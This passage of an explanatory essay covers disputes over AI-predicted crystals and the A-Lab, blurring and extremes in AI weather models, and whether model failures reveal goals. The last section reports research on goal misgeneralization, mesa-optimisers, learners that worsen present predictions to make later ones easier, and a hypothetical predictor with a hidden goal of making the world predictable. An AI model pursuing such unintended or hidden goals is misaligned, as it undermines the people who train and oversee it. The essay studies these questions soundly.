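The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, at first seemed to show that predicted crystals were easy to make. Its robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays, and a program judged whether the target compound had formed. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. They took the targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data.

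Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. An ordered crystal often produces extra X-ray peaks that the mixed version lacks. Without evidence of order, they argue, the simplest explanation is the known mixed compound. They think this applies to about two thirds of the claimed successes. Most of the others were previously reported compounds or mixtures of them.

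Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built the A-Lab, defended the results. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, Chemistry World reported, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In an *Author Correction*, the team later said that "novel" had meant new to its prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team had also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive.

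Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. If a program predicts an ordered crystal and the furnace produces a partly mixed one, the A-Lab team counts the target as made. Leeman and colleagues don't count it as a new compound unless someone shows that the order is real. Their standard is better for testing a prediction, because the order is often all that distinguishes the predicted crystal from a known one.

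In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied a strict standard to 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and analysed the results with X-rays. None of the compounds came from GNoME's list, but the databases rely on the same kind of calculation.

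Only 8 of the 34 targets formed an ordered crystal at the intended composition, and two of those didn't have the structure predicted to be most stable. Other chemists had already reported three of the eight. In ten more cases, elements that should have had separate positions appeared to share them, although X-rays couldn't distinguish the two arrangements in three of these. Eleven samples separated into several compounds. By the strictest count, the team found three new compounds: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

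The failures followed a pattern. Eleven of the targets met three conditions:

- the classifier from Jakob and colleagues gave a probability of mixing below 20 per cent;
- one of the databases, the Open Quantum Materials Database, listed the compound as stable; and
- at least one of its predicted low-energy structures would spring back if its atoms moved slightly.

Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this combination using the same 34 compounds, so it will probably work less well on new ones. Still, it suggests the predictions contain useful information that a simple list of "stable" crystals leaves out.

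The databases also contradict one another. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one, 14 are stable according to one database and unstable according to another. For two of the compounds, the databases differ by about 0.1 electronvolts per atom, roughly nine times GNoME's average error. Fitting the network more closely to such numbers would do little to help a chemist decide what to make.

GNoME's list has had some experimental support beyond the 736 matches that Merchant and colleagues reported. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes 16 attempts to make predicted compounds, of which seven succeeded. The researchers made one compound from GNoME's list, Nd₃BTeO₉, and then found a 2023 paper that had already reported making it. The compound could exist, as GNoME predicted, but it wasn't a new discovery.

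### Do newer generators do better than simple substitution?

A generative model proposes crystals directly, whereas GNoME filters a list of candidates. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) compared four generative models with two simple methods. One puts random elements into known structures if the electric charges balance. The other, ion exchange, takes a stable compound and swaps some of its elements for ones that often replace them in known crystals. For each method, they calculated the energies of 500 crystals that were not in the Materials Project.

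| Method | Stable | Crystals with a new structure type |
|---|---|---|
| Random elements in known structures | 1.4% | 0% |
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 0% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Ion exchange, which swaps elements within known crystal structures, produced three times as many stable crystals as the best generative model, but it can never produce a new type of structure. The generative models did produce new types, but none of the crystals with those new structures was stable. GNoME's main search also works by swapping elements, which probably helps explain both its high success rate and the complaint that its crystals are familiar.

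Generative models can be better at finding crystals with a particular electronic property. When Szymanski and Bartel looked for crystals with a band gap of about 3 electronvolts, 61.4 per cent of proposals from FTCP, a generative model, came close, compared with 37.2 per cent for ion exchange.

They also tried filtering the proposals with a network that estimates energies, like GNoME's. Its average error was 47 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom on crystals from ion exchange, but around 155 on those from CDVAE and MatterGen. They suspect the second group was too unlike the network's training data. If so, this is a true failure of the network, and it is worst for the most original proposals.

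Microsoft's MatterGen also shows how hard it is to recognise a known compound. Its developers made one of its predictions, TaCr₂O₆, in the laboratory, and the two metals shared positions in the resulting crystal. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) shows that this crystal has the same structure as a tantalum and chromium oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. The older compound was in the data used to check for novelty. But it has a slightly different ratio of the two metals, and the check didn't treat an ordered crystal as a version of one whose metals share positions.

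### Why weather forecasts blur

A weather model trained on squared error has a different problem, which also comes from its training target. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the west or the east of a coast, and will miss the middle. The wind will reach 40 metres per second where the storm hits and 10 in the other two regions. The table shows the total squared error over all three regions.

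| Forecast (west, middle, east) | Error if the storm hits the west | Error if it hits the east | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm in the west (40, 10, 10) | 0 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Storm in the east (10, 10, 40) | 1,800 | 0 | 900 |
| Average of the two (25, 10, 25) | 450 | 450 | 450 |

The forecast with the best score predicts strong but not dangerous winds at both ends of the coast, which will never happen. A sharp forecast in the wrong place is penalized twice, for the storm it predicted and for the storm it missed. Forecasting a storm halfway between the two positions would be even worse, with an error of 1,800 either way.

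The rain forecaster's 3 mm was the same kind of compromise. The effect grows with the length of the forecast because the weather is less certain further ahead. This is why GraphCast's forecasts became blurrier when its developers trained it on longer runs.

GenCast avoids the compromise by producing many separate forecasts. It is also trained with squared error, but the error measures how well it removes noise. At the start of a run, noise hides nearly everything, so the network's best estimate is still a blur of both storms. The program takes only a small step towards that estimate. The remaining noise may happen to look slightly more like a storm in the west, which shifts the next estimate west and the one after that further west. By the end, the forecast shows one full-strength storm. Over many runs, about half should show it in the west and half in the east.

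Other recent models, including FourCastNet 3 from Nvidia and Google's FGN, learn from a score for whole sets of forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance from forecast to outcome − ½ × average distance between two forecasts

A lower score is better. For the wind in the west, if half the forecasts are 40 and half are 10, the average distance to the outcome is 15 and the average distance between two forecasts is also 15, so the score is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. If every forecast is 25, the score is 15. If every forecast is 40, the score is either 0 or 30, which averages 15. The score therefore rewards forecasts that differ by the right amount.

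But it doesn't guarantee sensible maps. A set in which half the maps show storms at both ends and half show none would get the same score in every region, so developers need another way to make each map consistent.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Blurring concerns uncertainty about familiar weather. Forecasting something stronger than anything in the training data is a harder test. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this much as the OpenFold researchers tested unfamiliar protein folds. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, with and without tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the standard scale, then had each version forecast Category 5 storms.

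The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately, although it did about as well as the others on ordinary weather. It had learned from weaker cyclones but did not extend the pattern to stronger ones. Blurring can't explain why it did worse than the other versions on strong cyclones, because they all had the same design and loss.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong cyclones in other basins. In a later paper, they examined a similar case on land. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in GraphCast's training data, and GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers found that GraphCast had probably learned from comparable or heavier storms elsewhere, and saw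 no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

Other tests suggest that these models have learned a good deal of physics. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather on four problems unlike its training data. Each test disturbed an atmosphere averaged over many days, a state that never occurs in reality. One test added steady heating in the tropics. The model produced the pattern of winds that theory predicts near the heating, and large waves that spread towards the poles.

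Pangu-Weather responded correctly to a moderate disturbance, unlike AlphaFold 3, which in similar tests still put a molecule in a protein's binding site after researchers had filled it. But such a response doesn't show that a model can forecast a record storm.

### The argument about record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues, in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. The AI models had larger errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and predicted too few records.

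*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for heat. It compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with AI models that give a range of forecasts. The AI models did better in every region and at every forecast length considered, and missed fewer records. Wessel and colleagues argue that many earlier reports of failure came from comparing single forecasts that represent different quantities. A model trained on squared error gives the average of the possible outcomes, while a physics-based run gives one of them.

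Suppose a town's record is 40 °C, and the evidence leaves a 20 per cent chance of 42 °C tomorrow and an 80 per cent chance of 37 °C. A model trained on squared error would forecast the average, 38 °C, so it wouldn't forecast a record even if its estimate of the chances were perfect. A physics-based run with the same information would forecast a record one time in five. This supports Wessel and colleagues' explanation of why the AI models forecast too few records.

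Blurring explains the larger errors less well. On days when the temperature reaches 42 °C, the average forecast is 4 degrees too low. The physics-based run is exactly right one time in five and 5 degrees too low otherwise, so its average error is also 4 degrees, and its squared error is higher. Blurring alone should therefore not have made the AI models less accurate on record days. The older models probably had a real weakness there, which the newer ones have at least partly overcome.

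The success with heat is also consistent with Sun and colleagues' results. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be common in a hotter one, so a model can often learn about it from data for other places. It can't do this for a cyclone stronger than any recorded worldwide.

The newer models do well on cyclones like those in the records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions built for operational use improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the whole globe. Earlier models often matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast of a storm's path but consistently underestimated its winds, according to research cited in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025).

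Forecasters now use both AI and physics-based models. ECMWF runs its AIFS ensemble alongside its physics-based system, and both start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues describe AI models as a complement to physics-based ones, even though AI models now often score better on average. Keeping both makes sense while it is unclear how well AI models predict unprecedented storms.

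### Faulty answers and missing examples

In both fields, some failures would remain even if the network matched its training data perfectly, so more data of the same kind won't help much with them. GNoME's predictions would still be biased toward ordered crystals, and a weather model trained on squared error would still produce blurred forecasts. Weather models also underestimate cyclone strength because they learn from the ERA5 reconstruction, whose grid is too coarse to show the strongest winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that the operational models still predicted cyclone strengths close to ERA5's after further training on the more detailed data that ECMWF uses to start its forecasts.

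Other failures come from gaps in the training examples. Weather models are less vulnerable to these gaps because the same physical laws apply in every ocean and the models receive the same kinds of measurement everywhere. A model can therefore use what it learned from the Pacific to forecast a storm in the Atlantic. GNoME had no examples of mixed crystals to learn from. Its structural models take in one element per position, so the team couldn't have represented a randomly mixed crystal without inventing an arrangement of its atoms.

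Weather models are also tested more fairly than materials models. Nobody chooses tomorrow's weather because its forecast looked good, so errors in both directions come to light. Merchant and colleagues chose crystals from more than a billion candidates for their favorable calculated energies. Chemists who work through that list will therefore find far more errors that overstate a crystal's stability than errors that understate it.

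## Do these failures tell us anything about goals?

AlphaFold sometimes gives an unusual protein the structure of a familiar relative, and a weather model trained on squared error blurs two possible storms into one. These mistakes show the limits of what the models have learned. Mistakes can also reveal a system's goals, and the clearest examples come from reinforcement learning.

### The agent that ran past the coin

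In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

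They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence to bring about something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. That small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could then find coins anywhere.

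The agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times. But the program also has a critic, which predicts future reward, and the critic predicted the most reward just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its predictions.

The critic's mistake resembles AlphaFold's. The critic had learned that a wall goes with a reward, and it kept predicting the reward after the coin had moved. The agent's mistake involved many separate moves, which suited the obstacles in each new level and all led in the same direction. Describing the agent as trying to go right therefore helps us predict its moves in levels we haven't seen it play.

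Langosco and colleagues also tested this idea quantitatively, using Orseau's comparison of "agent" (goal-seeking) and "device" explanations on example paths through a small grid. In one example, the target had moved and the program went to its old location. That path was about 8 million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In another, the program had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. They estimated a 7 per cent probability that this program was goal-directed.

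### What would a predictor's version look like?

Langosco and colleagues say that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning. In a game, an agent's capability roughly corresponds to its understanding of how the game works, and its goal to the reward it seeks. A predictor has only a rule that turns inputs into outputs. When AlphaFold 3 leaves a molecule in a binding site that researchers have filled with bulky amino acids, we could say either that it failed to predict the altered protein or that it competently predicted the original one. It gives only one output, so we can't watch its later moves to see which description is better.

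A predictor whose errors depend on their consequences would be a closer counterpart. Suppose a town holds a food market on some days and an umbrella sale on others. The organisers cancel the market if the forecast is too wet and the sale if it is too dry. The forecaster receives the calendar as an input, although the events don't affect the weather. If, when its forecasts were wrong, they were always too wet before the market and too dry before the sale, it would look as if it wanted both events cancelled.

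Bengio and colleagues describe a similar sign of intention, which is reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. If the forecaster's errors were equally likely to be too wet or too dry, the chance of 20 errors in a row all favouring cancellation would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A general tendency to forecast too much rain couldn't explain this pattern either, because half of the errors in this pattern would have to be too dry.

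But errors can be too regular to be random and still not show a goal. AlphaFold often gave the protein BCCIPα the structure of a close relative, which random errors would almost never do. AlphaFold's training data explain this without a goal. Similarly, the town's forecaster might have learned to associate markets with rain because most of them took place in the wet season. We would have to rule out such explanations before calling its errors purposeful.

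The closest published experiment to such a test is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In each round, a learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so its best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round and therefore easy to predict. Guessing just above 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error. This reduces the total error over the two rounds if the first number's usual variation would have added more than that to the next round's error.

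Learners given ordinary supervised training passed this test, because they almost never worsened their present predictions to make later ones easier. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, this often produced learners that made this trade-off.

The same paper also shows that the pattern can appear even when training gives no credit for later results. In its task with rewards, a Q-learning program that counted only immediate reward kept giving some of it up in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its previous choice, so a sacrifice tended to coincide with the benefit of the previous sacrifice, and the program wrongly credited that benefit to its current choice.

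No one appears to have published such a test of AlphaFold, GNoME or GraphCast. One difficulty is that these models receive little information about how people will use their predictions. Researchers could compare AlphaFold's errors on drug targets with its errors on other proteins, but biologists have studied drug targets more closely, so AlphaFold's training data probably includes more structures like them. A fair comparison would have to match the proteins for similarity to the training data.

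### Does memorizing rule out having a goal?

AlphaFold relies partly on remembered structures, but that doesn't show that it lacks goals. Memorization limits what a system can do in unfamiliar situations, and a system can have a goal that it is bad at reaching. The program that memorized one route through the grid looked aimless because it couldn't cope with a new starting point, which doesn't show that it had no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise insist that a measure of goal-directedness should separate being directed towards a goal from being able to reach it.

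KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo examined 10 million, which can take more than an hour per move, the opponent still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

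The opponent isn't good at Go in general, and human amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

These defeats don't prove that KataGo has the goal of winning, but they give us no reason to stop attributing that goal to it. During most of these games, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and often the estimate collapsed only one move before the capture. Its moves made sense given that mistaken estimate. A human player who overlooks a trap still wants to win, and we can describe KataGo in the same way because it reliably wins by many different routes against other opponents.

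KataGo's knowledge of these positions was also hard to repair. Its developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. The original attack then stopped working, but the opponent trained further and won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes later versions of the attack, which won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network and 56 per cent against the one from May 2024. So a system that many people would say wants to win can have knowledge as patchy as AlphaFold's knowledge of fold-switching proteins.

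A system can also use accurate physics without having goals. Conventional weather programs calculate the motion of the air from the laws of physics, yet few people think they have goals. If AlphaFold had learned the exact physics of folding, it would predict better, but that alone would not give it goals.

On one account, pure memorization does rule out a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that a program that stores a separate answer for every input can't be an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. This would exclude the frozen irrigation controller, which only looks up stored numbers, although Butlin's account gives it a goal. AlphaFold can predict unfamiliar folds, so this argument wouldn't exclude it.

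### Could AlphaFold be searching for low energy?

The strongest argument that AlphaFold has a goal starts from its successes. Roney and Ovchinnikov found that it can recognise good structures without related sequences, and suggested that its later layers adjust a structure to lower its energy, according to an energy function learned in training. If so, the network might be trying out shapes and keeping those with low energy, which sounds more like pursuing a goal than looking up an answer.

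This possibility fits the definition of an optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues give: a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but that behaviour doesn't make it an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either. But they think training could in principle produce an optimiser in any sufficiently flexible learned system, so supervised learning doesn't rule it out.

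Such an optimiser's objective could differ from the one it was trained on. In one of their examples, training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door is red, so the agent may learn to search for red things. AlphaFold's loss measured the distance from recorded structures, but an AlphaFold that searched internally might instead have learned to look for shapes with low energy according to its own rough score.

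They also give a simple model of when training should produce a search. Suppose training can spend a total effort *P* on *N* different cases, each of which needs its own solution. Building a program that spends effort *x* on each case as it runs costs *f*(*x*) of that total. The effort that goes into each case is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 units, and building a program that adds 5 units of search to every case takes 200 of those units. With 10 cases, each case gets 100 units from training without search and 80 + 5 = 85 from training with search. With 1,000 cases, each gets 1 unit without search and 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 with it. Search becomes worthwhile when the cases are numerous and varied.

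Proteins are varied, and AlphaFold's repeated passes let it build on earlier results. Hubinger and colleagues expect both features to favour learned optimisation. But their model assumes that no solution works for more than one case. AlphaFold can use the same clues from related sequences for many proteins, so it needs less search than their model implies. Protein structure prediction is also narrow and doesn't involve predicting people, and they expect each of these traits to make optimisers less common.

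There is some direct evidence against a search. *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box* (Clore, Thole and colleagues, 2026) studies how AlphaFold comes to predict one structure of a fold-switching protein instead of the other, and finds that a linear classifier can sometimes reproduce the result. A linear classifier checks whether a weighted sum of input features passes a threshold, so it doesn't compare candidate structures. The paper then extends this classifier to find mutations that make AlphaFold predict the wrong structure.

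This makes an elaborate search less likely in those cases, but it doesn't exclude one. If a marble starts on a ridge between two valleys, a simple rule based on its starting position may predict where it ends up, even though it rolls downhill all the way. To know whether AlphaFold searches, researchers would have to find the intermediate steps and show that they affect the answer. Researchers have done something similar with a chess network.

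### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a network with a search, as AlphaZero does. The paper examines the network without the search. The network gives each legal move a probability.

Although Leela is known for learning from its own games, this version of the network was trained by supervised learning on the results of an earlier version's searches. Jenner and colleagues also tuned it to see only the current board, so it couldn't carry over a plan from earlier moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the tuned network performs as well as the original.

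The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker network did not. Each had one winning line, consisting of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, sometimes followed by more. They looked for signs that the network took the player's next move into account when choosing the first:

- **Altering one square.** The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square. The team replaced those for one square with numbers from a slightly different position. Doing this for the square where the player's next move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or the altered position, even the most sensitive square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.
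- **Cutting one connection.** One part of the network often passes information from that later square to the square where the first move lands. Removing this single connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Reading out the move.** A simple probe of the network's internal activity identified the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

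This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it compares several lines of play, so it may follow only one promising line.

Later work found that even genuine look-ahead may not determine a network's output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network found the winning move in a middle layer but chose a different one in its final output, even though the look-ahead worked normally. Most of the winning moves involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the team weakened that tendency, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

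In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and their reasons were only theoretical. Sandmann and colleagues cite more recent studies that found planning inside networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban. So networks can learn to plan, and Leela's network shows that supervised learning is enough to produce look-ahead. If AlphaFold also learned to search, the question would be what that search was about.

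### A search that ends in an output

A program can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly averaging it with 2 divided by the guess. From 1.5 it goes to 1.4167 and then to 1.41422. If someone changed the guess to 3 halfway through, the program would still reach the right answer. It searches and corrects for disturbances, but its target is only a property of the number it outputs.

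If AlphaFold searches for low energy, its search is of this kind. It would compare shapes by how well they suit the sequence, which doesn't depend on anything that happens after it outputs one. On the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, AlphaFold scores zero for goal-directedness towards the protein's actual shape, but it could still count as directed towards giving a low-energy answer. That would be enough for a goal on Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

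Leela's network and AlphaFold both run once and stop, but they differ in what is useful for them to represent. In chess, a move is good because of the positions it leads to, so a network that looks ahead represents events that its own output will help to bring about. A protein's correct structure doesn't depend on what a biologist does next, so representing the biologist would not help AlphaFold to predict it.

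This also limits the argument from learned optimisation. When training produces an internal search, it does so because the search helps with the task. A search through possible protein shapes might help AlphaFold, but a search through the effects of its predictions would use up capacity without reducing its error. AlphaFold also learned from sequences and structures, which contain little information about its users.

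*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses a predictor that tries to maximise the accuracy of its predictions over the long term. Making the world more predictable could be a good strategy for such a system, but it would have to know how people respond to its answers and aim for accuracy on future questions as well as the present one. Bengio and colleagues argue that this strategy would require many coordinated errors, and that training on fixed data gives the predictor no signal to guide it towards them. This makes a hidden goal unlikely but doesn't exclude it, and they accept that a network may contain information it can't express in words.

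### What would change the verdict?

The evidence so far gives no good reason to say that AlphaFold aims at anything beyond its own output. Some experiments could change this.

Researchers could test AlphaFold for an internal search by repeating the Leela experiments on it, looking in its layers for rejected candidate structures and a score that ranks them. If altering only the score changed which structure the network produced, AlphaFold would meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. It would then have a narrow goal, such as finding a shape with low learned energy.

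Showing that the network has a goal about the world would require different evidence. We would need to find that it represents what happens after its prediction, such as whether a laboratory makes the protein, and that changing this representation changes the predicted structure. Finding the representation alone wouldn't be enough, since the network in the chess engine Leela often computes the winning move but plays another.

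Researchers could also look for errors that depend on their consequences. They could label each protein at random with one of two uses and train a new network on the labelled sequences. In the test, overstating a protein's stability would lead to an experiment under one label and prevent it under the other. The labels would carry no information about the structure, so an accurate predictor should ignore them. If the network's errors consistently made experiments more likely under both labels, and nothing in its training data explained the pattern, attributing a goal to the network would help us predict its behaviour.
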